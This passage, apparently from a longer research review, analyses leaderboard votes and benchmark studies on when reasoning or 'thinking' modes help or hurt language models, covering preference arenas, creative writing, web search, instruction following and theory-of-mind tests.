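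A model's rank is one more than the number of competitors whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. This makes the ranks rough, since two models with slightly different scores can share a rank, and a small change in score can move a model several places. Even so, nothing in the uncorrected ranks suggests that voters disliked the thinking versions of the Opus models.

Style control can create a deficit for the thinking mode even when voters have no preference. Suppose, for example, that voters split evenly between a model's two modes, that thinking takes 20 seconds longer, and that across all models each extra 10 seconds is associated with a gain of 12 points. Style control would then rate the thinking mode 24 points below the non-thinking mode.

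Whether that is fair depends on why voters favoured slow responses. Scale AI suspects that people unconsciously take a long wait as a sign of careful work. If so, the lower scores are closer to what a judge who saw only the text would have decided. But the correction, like length control, can also remove part of a real improvement, here one that comes from thinking. Scale AI acknowledges that factors missing from its regression could explain the preference. An experiment could settle the matter by holding back the faster response until both were ready. Without one, the uncorrected ranks probably overstate the benefit of thinking, and the corrected ranks may understate it.

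The wait may also make the vote less blind. The application hides the models' names, but users can guess which model was thinking when one response starts immediately and the other starts after a long pause.

Formatting also affected votes on other thinking models. OpenAI's o3 often returned text without Markdown, which voters disliked. Correcting for formatting alone moved it from 9th to 5th, but applying all three corrections returned it to 9th. Without style control, someone might have attributed the effect of missing headings and lists to thinking.

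### Difficult prompts

The most direct test in the report uses only comparisons between the thinking and non-thinking versions of Claude models. Scale AI had a language model rate the difficulty of every prompt from 1 to 5 and combined the ratings into three groups. The thinking versions did better on the difficult prompts (4 and 5), but thinking made little difference on the easy and moderate ones.

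Most prompts on Showdown were in the easy and moderate groups, so the gain on difficult ones had little effect on the ranking. If a tenth of prompts were difficult, and thinking won 60% of those and 50% of the rest, its overall win rate would be 51%. The most common tasks were questions, small talk and writing, while coding made up 12.4% of prompts and reasoning 4.0%.

The rating instructions define a prompt's difficulty by the education someone would need to answer it. A business analysis of five large companies counts as moderate, a comparison of two mechanisms inside language models as difficult, and an Olympiad mathematics problem as extremely difficult. By this definition, a eulogy or a plan for a difficult conversation with a parent could count as easy, although writing it well is hard. The difficult group probably contained much of the mathematics and advanced coding. Scale AI did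 not separate subject from difficulty, so the result could be just the familiar gain on technical problems, or it could extend to expert questions about law or history.

### Expert prompts on Arena

Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compares each model's general score with its score on Arena Expert, a separate ranking introduced in November 2025 and based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. The comparison uses data from December 1, applies style control and excludes models rated below 1300. That left 139 models, 42 with thinking and 97 without.

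The median thinking model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, and the median non-thinking model scored 9 points lower. If two such models were equal on general prompts, this 24-point relative shift would give the thinking model a win rate of about 53% on expert prompts. Arena describes this as a clear advantage for thinking models.

The two groups also differ in age, which complicates the comparison. Companies began selling thinking models only in late 2024, so nearly all the older models are in the non-thinking group. Newer models tend to do better on expert prompts whether they think or not. Among Anthropic's models, the only families whose scores fell were Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5, which have no thinking mode. Among OpenAI's models, o3, o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5's successors gained, while the GPT-4 family lost between 13 and 39 points.

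A difference in age can produce a gap without any effect from thinking. Suppose every newer model gains 20 points on expert prompts and every older one loses 15. If 80% of thinking models are new but only 30% of the others are, the averages are

> thinking: 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 15 = +13
>
> non-thinking: 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 15 = −4.5

These invented numbers give a gap of 17.5 points, most of what Arena observed.

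Size can have the same effect. Google had the widest gap of any company, with its thinking models averaging +16 points and its others −29. Its non-thinking group includes the open Gemma models, which are much smaller than its Gemini models and lost between 33 and 70 points. Early thinking models also lost points. The score of o1-preview fell by 11 on expert prompts, and DeepSeek's two R1 models fell by 1 and 6.

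Comparing the same model with and without thinking avoids these problems, but the two such comparisons that can be worked out from the analysis give opposite results. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 85 points without thinking, more than any other model, but only about 52 with it. Grok 4.1, from xAI, lost 25 points without thinking. Its family averaged a loss of 8 points, so thinking must have reduced the loss or turned it into a gain.

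These numbers are changes in score, so they don't show which version experts preferred. Opus 4.5 without thinking rose 85 points, from 1460 on general prompts to 1545 on expert ones. The thinking version rose 52 points, so it would have needed a general score of about 1493 to match that. A 33-point lead on general prompts would be large for two modes of one model, so the non-thinking version probably did at least as well with experts. But Arena gives no confidence intervals, and expert prompts are a small part of all votes, so the difference between the two gains may be partly noise.

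### Overall scores of the same model

Across all Arena prompts, a strong model can score almost the same with and without thinking. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* lists scores from earlier in 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had 1502 with thinking and 1501 without, each with a 95% interval of ±6 points.

Grok 4.1 shows a larger difference. LLM Stats' *LMArena Text Leaderboard* lists scores of 1483 with thinking and 1465 without, which xAI reported itself. The 18-point lead implies a 52.6% win rate for the thinking version. So on a mixture of questions, code, mathematics and writing, thinking gave one of these models no advantage and raised the other's win rate by a few percentage points.

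### Creative writing

Arena's creative-writing board has more pairs. In 16 of them, Arena lists a model under the same name with and without thinking (or at high effort and without a stated effort level). These were their ranks among 425 models on November 22, 2026:

| Model | With thinking | Without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 37 |
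| Claude Opus 4.1 | 57 | 63 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 74 | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 120 | 141 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 127 | 157 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83 | 104 |
| Grok 4.1 | 85 | 80 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 148 | 151 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 113 | 140 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 147 | 107 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 134 | 102 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 132 | 117 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 206 | 185 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 222 | 168 |

The thinking version ranked higher in nine pairs and lower in seven. In four more pairs, the developers released the thinking and ordinary versions as separate models (three from Qwen3 and one from Olmo 3.1), and the thinking version ranked higher in only one. With these included, the thinking version ranked higher in ten pairs and lower in ten. Thinking therefore doesn't consistently improve creative writing, at least as Arena's voters judge it.

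The order within a pair is fairly stable. In May 2026, the thinking version already ranked higher for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 and lower for Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1. None of the 16 pairs changed order between the boards that Arena (2026) published on November 20 and November 22. But this stability is only weak evidence that the differences are real, because each new board keeps most of the old votes, so a model that was lucky early on can stay ahead for months.

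The November board has no confidence intervals, but an earlier copy shows how wide they usually are. On March 3, Arena (2026) gave most models with 5,000 to 6,500 creative-writing votes a margin of 8 or 9 points either way. Models with around 1,100 votes had margins of about 18. For the difference between two models, the margins combine:

> √(9² + 9²) ≈ 13 points

Opus 4.7 scored 1489 with thinking and 1482 without. That 7-point gap, equivalent to a 51% win rate, is well within the combined margin of error of the two scores. Even the model with the most votes in March (28,394) had a margin of 6 points, so two models with that many votes would have a combined margin of over 8.

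Ranks exaggerate differences where many models have similar scores. In the March copy, the 37th and 47th models were 8 points apart, so the ten places between the two versions of Sonnet 4.5 probably mean little, as do the even smaller gaps for Grok 4.1, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1. The 74th and 95th models were 24 points apart in March, and the 168th and 222nd were 73 points apart. The benefit for Opus 4 and GPT-5.1 and the loss for Qwen3-235B are therefore more likely to be real, although November's board has more models, so the score differences between ranks are probably smaller.

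The results also seem to depend on who made the model. Thinking ranked higher in six of the seven Claude pairs and lower in three of the four DeepSeek pairs. The DeepSeek exception, V3.1, is odd because thinking ranked 27 places higher there but 40 places lower in Terminus, an update of the same model. Either the update changed how the two modes write, or the scores are very noisy. Noise is a realistic possibility, since several DeepSeek models had fewer than 2,000 votes in March and margins of error of 14 points or more.

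Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ranked higher with thinking on the Arena creative writing board but lower on Showdown. Part of this conflict comes from Showdown's corrections, since without them each Opus model was level with and without thinking. The requests also differ, because the Arena board covers only creative writing, while Showdown's users asked for many things besides fiction. Both results are consistent with thinking helping slightly on stories and making no difference, or hurting slightly, on everyday questions.

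Comparisons across models also suggest that thinking isn't what makes a model good at creative writing. GPT-4.5 Preview, a February 2025 model that doesn't think before responding, ranked 71st, far above GPT-5 at high effort (163rd). The top ten entries on the November board are all set to high, extra-high or maximum effort, but this doesn't show that effort caused their high ranks. They are also among the newest models, and most have no version without thinking in the published ranks.

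On-off comparisons will probably become harder to find. The autumn 2026 entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* use labels such as "high" and "max", which describe how much a model thinks rather than whether it thinks. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward*, a news article, describes an adaptive mode in which the model determines whether and how much to reason. Votes on a model in this mode can't isolate the effect of thinking unless the site also records when the model thought.

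### Questions that need a web search

A model that searches the web has more to think about, because it has to choose between sources and combine them. Between March and May 2025, *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on 13 models that could search the web. Only 19.3% of the requests asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like recommendations, explanations, analysis or a synthesis of several sources.

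Thinking models generally did better, and the top three models overall had average win rates above 60%. While thinking, the models broke questions into parts, backtracked, re-ranked the pages they had found and discarded irrelevant ones. These steps would plausibly improve a response about current events or which laptop to buy, but they have no equivalent in writing a poem.

Miroyan and colleagues caution that their analysis is correlational. The amount of text a model retrieves also matters. Perplexity's sonar-pro, a non-thinking model, won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large amount of search results and 57.6% with a medium amount. With the large amount, it did about as well as the leading thinking models.

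Length is another possible reason for thinking models' lead, since a response one standard deviation longer than its rival had about a 58% chance of winning, other things being equal. The number of citations doesn't explain the lead. Voters favoured responses with more citations, but thinking models cited fewer sources than similar models that didn't think, presumably because they had filtered some out.

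### Errors that voters don't notice

The same votes show that a response can look more reliable than it is. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check whether cited pages supported the claims attached to them in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim were associated with more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but irrelevant citations had nearly the same association (0.273). In an otherwise even contest, an increase of one standard deviation in either would raise the chance of winning to about 57%. Voters apparently rewarded citations without checking whether they supported the claims.

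This matters for thinking because one of its main uses is to catch mistakes. Any difference that voters miss pulls the win rate towards 50%, as an unreliable judge of fiction does. If thinking corrects errors in 10% of responses and changes nothing else, the win rate is 55% when voters notice every correction. If they notice a quarter of them, it is just over 51%, or about 9 Elo points, which is less than the margin of error for many pairs on the creative-writing board. A user who asks whether a landlord can keep a deposit may be unable to tell a correct response from a confident wrong one, and won't find out until after voting. So thinking may improve advice and factual answers even when the gap between modes is small. A small gap is better evidence that thinking adds little to small talk or a limerick, where the reader can see nearly everything that matters.

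Votes also have a more basic limit, because people disagree. When three experts reviewed 100 of the Search Arena comparisons, they agreed with the user's choice 68% of the time, excluding ties. Some of that disagreement must be error, but some is legitimate, since only the user knows what they wanted from the response.

### Who asks, and what they ask

Average votes depend on the mix of prompts that voters choose. Thinking looked unhelpful on Showdown partly because most people asked easy questions. It would probably look more helpful for the same models on a site whose visitors test them with riddles and hard problems. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records the removal of duplicate prompts and prompts that reveal a model's identity. Removing these limits two distortions, but it doesn't make the remaining prompts representative of what people ask at work or at home.

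Users also adapt their requests to the tool. Someone who expects a quick reply may never paste in a 30-page contract and ask for its three worst clauses, though thinking could help most with that kind of request. Showdown and Arena can't measure the benefit of thinking on requests that users don't make.

Finally, even two modes of the same model can differ in more than whether they think. Training may have weakened the mode without thinking, as Aggarwal and colleagues suspect for some hybrid models, or the developer may have spent more effort polishing that mode for chat. The resulting bias can favor different modes at different companies, which may be why the Claude and DeepSeek pairs give conflicting results on creative writing.

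## Tests on which thinking lowers performance

Some researchers have looked for tasks on which thinking makes a model perform worse. Most of these tasks have definite answers, and few resemble what people ask a chatbot for, but knowing why thinking hurts performance on them may help predict which other requests it would harm.

### Tasks on which deliberation harms people

Psychologists know of tasks that people do worse when they put their reasoning into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six of these tasks for language models, some of which could also read images, and ran each with and without chain of thought. Chain of thought consistently made the models worse on three of them:

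- In the artificial-grammar task, a small set of hidden rules generates strings of letters. The model sees 15 strings that follow the rules and has to say whether a new one does. Half of the new strings do, and the other half have one wrong letter. There were 4,400 questions from 100 grammars.
- In the face-recognition task, the model sees a face and picks the same person from five pictures. All the faces fit the same description of age, hair, eye colour and so on, so a description in words doesn't help. There were 500 questions.
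- In the exception task, the model learns to sort ten vehicles into two groups, with feedback after each guess. One feature predicts the group for eight of the ten, and the licence plate identifies every vehicle. The model goes through the list until it gets all ten right or has made 15 passes. There were 240 lists.

| Model | Grammar, direct (%) | Grammar, chain of thought (%) | Faces, direct (%) | Faces, chain of thought (%) | Passes, direct | Passes, chain of thought |
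|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 | 64.4 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 67.7 | 97.8 | 94.8 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 54.6 | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would give 50% on the grammars and 20% on the faces. Four Llama models also did worse on the grammars with chain of thought, by 2 to 9 points. The abstract gives a larger loss of 36.3 points, but this compares two different models on a subset of 440 questions, where o1-preview scored 57.7% and GPT-4o without chain of thought scored 94.0%. GPT-4o's own drop of 23 points is better evidence of the effect of reasoning.

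The exception task shows most clearly what went wrong. With chain of thought, GPT-4o kept classifying only about eight of the ten vehicles correctly, the same number as the simple rule. The conversation already contained the correct answers for all ten, and without chain of thought the model usually got them all right by the second or third pass. When Liu and colleagues told the models to match licence plates, chain of thought did as well as answering directly. So the models could reach the right method by reasoning, but by default they looked for a general rule.

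Deliberation also hurts people on the other three tasks, but models did not show the same effect. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Chain of thought raised GPT-4o's accuracy on such pairs from about 52% to 94%, although Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 4 to 8 points on the two larger sets of pairs. On a puzzle about tilting glasses of water, which people solve better by imagining the movement, chain of thought made no significant difference. People who deliberate over a long list of facts about four apartments tend to choose badly, probably because they can't remember all of it. Models can reread the whole list, and chain of thought mostly helped them. When the best apartment was clearly better than the rest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found it 95% of the time with chain of thought and 81% without.

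Liu and colleagues checked whether human failures are a good guide to where models fail by drawing 100,000 random samples from Sprague and colleagues' comparisons. None had an average loss in performance as large as that of the six tasks Liu and colleagues tested. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Liu and colleagues' 50 results come from only those six tasks and aren't independent. The tasks were also chosen to produce failures, so they can't show how often thinking fails on ordinary requests.

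The models in this study date from 2024, and only o1-preview had been trained to think, so the sizes of the losses are now mainly of historical interest. The losses also show no clear trend with ability. GPT-4o was the best at grammars and lost the most, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best at faces and lost only 3 points.

### Simple constraints

Constraints such as a word limit are much closer to everyday use. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on IFEval and on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions that combine several requirements, some of which depend on others. The researchers got most of the models to think by prompting them to reason step by step before answering, and scored only the answer.

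On IFEval, the prompt lowered accuracy in 12 of the 13 models in the main results table, and the average loss across all 13 was 5.6 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost the most, falling from 75.2% to 59.0%, and Mixtral 8x7B was the only one to improve. Every model lost accuracy on ComplexBench, from 0.1 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 10 points for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters.

Models trained to think lost much less:

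| Comparison | IFEval | ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 90.6 → 90.2 | 69.8 → 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2 → 83.3 | 71.2 → 71.1 |

Li and colleagues describe these as consistent drops, but a score near 90% on 541 prompts has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so all four differences could be due to chance. The large losses came from telling a model to reason before following instructions without having trained it to do so. Bhaskar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also found large losses on chat in that setting.

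Li and colleagues also read all the IFEval responses and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench. Reasoning often helped with format, such as producing valid JSON, and with unusual word requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content but failed to meet a simpler requirement, such as a word limit. It also led models to add helpful extras that broke a rule, such as an English translation in a response that was supposed to be entirely in another language.

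In one example, a user asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to name a fashion company and to repeat the request before responding. The model repeated the request only with thinking on. However, it chose the name "Cipher" while thinking and then proposed "Thread" in its response, so the thinking didn't fully determine the response.

### Attention to the constraints

Li and colleagues explain the losses by where the model's attention goes. When a language model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. Let C be the tokens in the prompt that state the constraints, and aⱼ the weight on token j, averaged over the parts of a layer that calculate attention. Constraint attention is then the average weight on those tokens:

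> constraint attention = (1 / |C|) × Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C

Constraint attention, averaged over the tokens of the answer, was usually lower in runs with reasoning than in runs without it. In the main example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, constraint attention fell more on prompts where reasoning hurt performance than on prompts where reasoning helped.

Some of this drop in attention is automatic, because the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly, and the prompt and the answer so far have 100 tokens each. Every token gets a weight of 1/200. If the model has also written a 300-token thought, every token gets 1/500, a drop of 60% even though the model isn't neglecting the constraints in particular. The measure also doesn't count attention to the thought, where the model may have copied the constraints. The larger drop on prompts where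 reasoning did harm is better evidence, since dilution alone doesn't obviously explain it. If dilution caused the errors, longer reasoning should have produced more of them, but Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and how well models followed instructions.

### Which on-off differences are real?

Several studies from 2026 compare the same model with thinking on and off. When both settings get the same questions, only the questions on which one is right and the other wrong tell us which is better. Let b be the number that only the thinking setting gets right, and c the number that only the direct setting gets right. Then

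> z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond 2 in either direction is hard to put down to chance.

*SyntaxBench* shows the most statistically certain loss. In this test, Qwen3.6-27B judged whether each of 800 strings of letters was a palindrome. When the prompt included four worked examples, accuracy was 95.2% without thinking and 88.6% with it. The published odds ratio of 27.5 corresponds to 55 strings that the model got right only without thinking and 2 that it got right only with thinking, so z is about −7. Nearly all of the loss came from real palindromes that the model rejected. But with no examples, thinking raised accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5%. Most people who ask a chatbot such a question give no examples, so the gain is more relevant to them than the loss.

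*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses arguments from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and acknowledge replies that change their mind. The model reads a post and a reply, then chooses from four options to predict the poster's belief, emotion and intent in their next message. In another task, it rates two replies to the same post and should give the higher rating to the one that changed the poster's mind. The table shows how many points three Qwen3.5 models gained or lost with thinking on.

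| Task | Questions | 4B | 35B | 397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 400 | −2.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |
| Emotion | 400 | −0.25 | +5.5 | +7.75 |
| Intent | 400 | −0.25 | −7.25 | −0.5 |
| More persuasive reply | 200 | +2.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

With thinking, the largest model answered 31 more of the 400 emotion questions correctly. This gain is probably real, because it is statistically significant unless more than about 240 answers changed between right and wrong. The same model's loss on belief was only 6 questions, which would be significant only if no more than 9 answers changed. All three models did worse on belief, but three results would point the same way a quarter of the time even if thinking had no effect, so the loss may be noise. The 35B model's loss on intent is large enough to take seriously, but the scores of the other two sizes hardly changed.

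Zamani and colleagues suggest that careful reading helps with emotions because they are implicit in the text, whereas people state their beliefs openly. This seems plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. A language model wrote the answer key, and when three people checked a sample, they agreed with one another least on emotion.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) has even smaller samples. Its 100 questions are easy for people but lead models toward the wrong answer. For example, should you walk or drive to return a rental car if the agency is across the street? Thinking raised overall scores from 70.7% to 74.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 77.3% to 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, but it lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics by 26.7 points and Opus 4.6's score on the scope of words by 20.

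Each category has only five questions. Tang reports ten runs of each question but also 300 responses per model, which is three runs. Every published category change is a multiple of one fifteenth, which fits three runs. The loss of 26.7 points is therefore probably 4 responses out of 15, and a single question going from always right to always wrong would account for 20 of those points. The only large change that occurred in both models was a gain of 27 to 33 points on questions about what a speaker really means. Without thinking, Opus 4.6 scored 6 points higher when the questions were translated into Chinese, twice the gain from turning on thinking with the English questions.

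### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and feel. Many requests to chatbots depend on it, such as how to word an apology. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three sets of multiple-choice questions. HiToM covers nested beliefs (what Anna thinks Ben thinks Carl believes) in stories with deceptive characters, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers many kinds of mental state. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the ordinary model or setting to the thinking one.

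| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, off and on | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, off and on | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |

Performance was worse with thinking in every comparison on ToMATO and better in every comparison on ToMBench. Gong and colleagues conclude that progress in formal reasoning doesn't fully transfer to social reasoning. They attribute the failures partly to what they call slow thinking collapse, as errors were concentrated in the longest responses, particularly on HiToM. Raising o3's effort setting from lowest to highest also lowered its HiToM accuracy from 83.8% to 69.3%.

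Another possible explanation is that Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever they could. DeepSeek-R1's wrong responses on HiToM cluster around 8,000 to 10,000 characters, or 2,000 to 2,500 tokens at a typical four characters per token, so many of them may have been cut off before the model gave an answer. When Gong and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's thoughts at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%, compared with 55.8% without thinking. This gain is consistent with unfinished thoughts having caused the errors, but it could also have come from stopping the model before it replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

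The answer options also caused some of the trouble. HiToM questions can have 15 options, and the thinking models often looked for a reason to pick one instead of following the story. When the options were removed, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose to 62.9% with thinking on and fell to 51.0% with thinking off, so thinking went from 8 points behind to 12 points ahead. The version without options is closer to a real request, because a user who asks why a friend is upset doesn't supply a list of answers.

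ToMATO is still the test on which thinking lowers scores most consistently, but the size of the loss is uncertain. On HiToM, Qwen3-32B without thinking scored 58.6% in one experiment and 52.5% in another, a difference of 6.1 points, which is larger than any of the five ToMATO losses. DeepSeek-V3's HiToM scores also differed, at 69.4% and 66.5%. Limiting Qwen3-32B's thoughts to 1,000 tokens reduced its ToMATO loss from 1.8 points to 0.4.

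### Explanations and their predictions

The losses have at least three plausible explanations, and each predicts harm to different preference-judged requests.

One explanation is that words capture some patterns badly. This fits the grammar and face tasks, and it predicts that thinking will also lower performance on ordinary requests where the user shows what they want instead of describing it. For example, someone might paste in five product descriptions and ask for a sixth in the same voice. A model that thinks first may reduce the voice to a few traits, such as short sentences and dry jokes, and then overdo them. Having the examples in the prompt while it writes the response may not prevent this, since GPT-4o lost 23 points on the grammar task even though the strings were still in the prompt. The explanation predicts no loss when the user states the requirements in words, as with a meal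 plan for a fixed budget.

If thinking instead draws the model's attention away from the instructions, the losses should appear on requests with several small requirements, especially after a long thought. Having the model restate the requirements just before responding should then remove most of the loss. Li and colleagues' finding about length is evidence against at least the simplest form of this account. A preference score might also miss these losses if the judge overlooks constraints such as word limits.

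*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also attributes the losses from long reasoning to limited attention, and contrasts this with an older account in which small errors accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong and the model never corrects itself, the chance that 50 steps are all right is

> 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Accumulated errors could well explain failures on tasks involving letters or nested beliefs, but they are a poor explanation for a bad condolence note, because writing one doesn't depend on a long chain of steps.

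The remaining explanation is second-guessing, in which the model has a good answer but abandons it after more thinking. Tang suggests this for the physics questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, notes that models sometimes discard correct answers they have been given and start thinking again. If second-guessing is the cause, the right answer should appear in the thought before the wrong one in the response, which is easy to check on questions with known answers.

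Second-guessing should do less harm to creative writing, because a model that abandons one good opening for a story may well replace it with another. It could do more harm to advice, by turning a clear recommendation into a list of reservations. Wu and colleagues' specific prompt would make this easy to test, since every thought contains a draft that a judge could compare with the final response without knowing which was which.

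Thinking can also lead a model to a conclusion before it has looked for evidence. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a model that reasoned that an online document was inaccessible and gave up without trying to open it. In another case, the model made a mistake calculating in its thought and never ran the code that would have solved the problem. With thinking off, it used the code correctly. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common the problem is, but a model that fails this way would serve users badly when they ask for current prices or opening hours.

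The main gap in the evidence is that nearly all of these tests score accuracy, and they use finished models that had not been trained with preferences to think about the tasks in question. A loss in such a test doesn't mean that thinking would still lower performance after that training. In Thought Preference Optimization, thinking started 7.6 points behind answering directly on AlpacaEval 2 and finished ahead. But training doesn't always help. Thinking led to losses on IFEval in the matched experiments, and performance fell on number-only school mathematics questions.

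### Choosing when to think

If thinking helps with some requests and harms others, a model could think only when it is likely to help. Li and colleagues tested two ways of deciding when to reason. Either the model reads the instruction and decides for itself, or a separate classifier decides. They trained one classifier for each model on half of the prompts to predict when reasoning would improve the result, then tested it on the other half.

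Both methods usually did better than always reasoning, and the classifier did so more consistently. A fairer baseline is never reasoning, and against it the classifier did poorly on IFEval, scoring higher in only 3 of the 13 models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 59.0% when it always reasoned, 69.7% with the classifier and 75.2% when it never reasoned. The comparison is slightly rough because the classifier's score covers only half of the prompts. On ComplexBench, the classifier's scores were mostly within a point of those for never reasoning.

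The models chose to reason on most of the prompts where reasoning would help, but also on many others. Suppose that out of 100 requests, thinking improves 20 responses, worsens 15 and makes no difference to 65. Always thinking gives a net gain of 5. A model that thinks on 16 of the 20 and 6 of the 15 gains 10, but one that thinks on 18 of the 20 and 14 of the 15 gains only 4, less than if it always thought. Choosing when to think therefore improves quality over always thinking only if the model can distinguish helpful cases from harmful ones, although any model that often skips thinking will save computation and waiting time.

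Li and colleagues also tried two remedies that keep the reasoning. Adding three or four corrected examples to the prompt helped some models but badly hurt others; Llama-3.1-70B's IFEval score fell from 77.3% to 44.5%. Asking the model to review its reasoning and answer, and revise them if necessary, worked better. On IFEval, this beat direct answering in 7 of the 13 models, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 74.3%, compared with 57.7% for reasoning alone and 63.6% for direct answering. However, the review requires a second pass, and on ComplexBench it made most models worse than reasoning alone. The IFEval result is some evidence against the second-guessing explanation, since a review gives the model another chance to abandon a correct answer.

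Another approach is to stop a model's thinking early, which Gong and colleagues did once the model had written "wait" more than a set number of times. This raised an R1 model with 32 billion parameters from 57.1% to 70.1% on HiToM. For Qwen3-8B, it recovered nearly all of the performance lost to thinking, with scores of 55.7% on HiToM and 70.0% on ToMATO, both very slightly below those with thinking off.

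Choosing perfectly when to think could in principle do much better than always thinking. On HiToM's hardest questions, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both settings, 49 only with thinking on and 39 only with thinking off. Always thinking would therefore get 107 right, while choosing the better setting for each question would get 146. Any real method of choosing is unlikely to come close to 146, because some of the answers that only one setting got right must have been lucky, and nothing in the question could predict them.

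*Thinker* (2025) trains a model to decide when to think at length. The model gives a quick answer, checks it, and thinks at length only if the check fails. It then summarises its reasoning, which seems to improve later quick answers. Their average accuracy was 26.8% with this step in training and 24.8% without it. Thinker was trained on mathematics, where a program can check whether the quick answer was right. There is no such check for a quick draft of a wedding speech, so the model would have to judge the draft itself.

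For preference-judged requests, Scale AI's difficulty ratings could be a starting point for deciding when a model should think, since thinking helped Claude models mainly on the difficult prompts. But the ratings reflect how much education a prompt calls for, so a system that relied on them might skip thinking for a eulogy and use it for a routine question about tax law.

A developer could instead train a chooser on preferences directly, by writing responses to each request with and without thinking and asking a judge which is better. If the judge is right 70% of the time, one comparison gives the wrong label for 30% of the requests on which there is a real difference. Taking the majority of five comparisons, each with fresh responses, would raise the share of correct labels to

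> 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

This assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge consistently overlooks word limits, five comparisons will repeat the same mistake, and the chooser will learn to turn thinking on for requests where thinking makes the model ignore the word limit.
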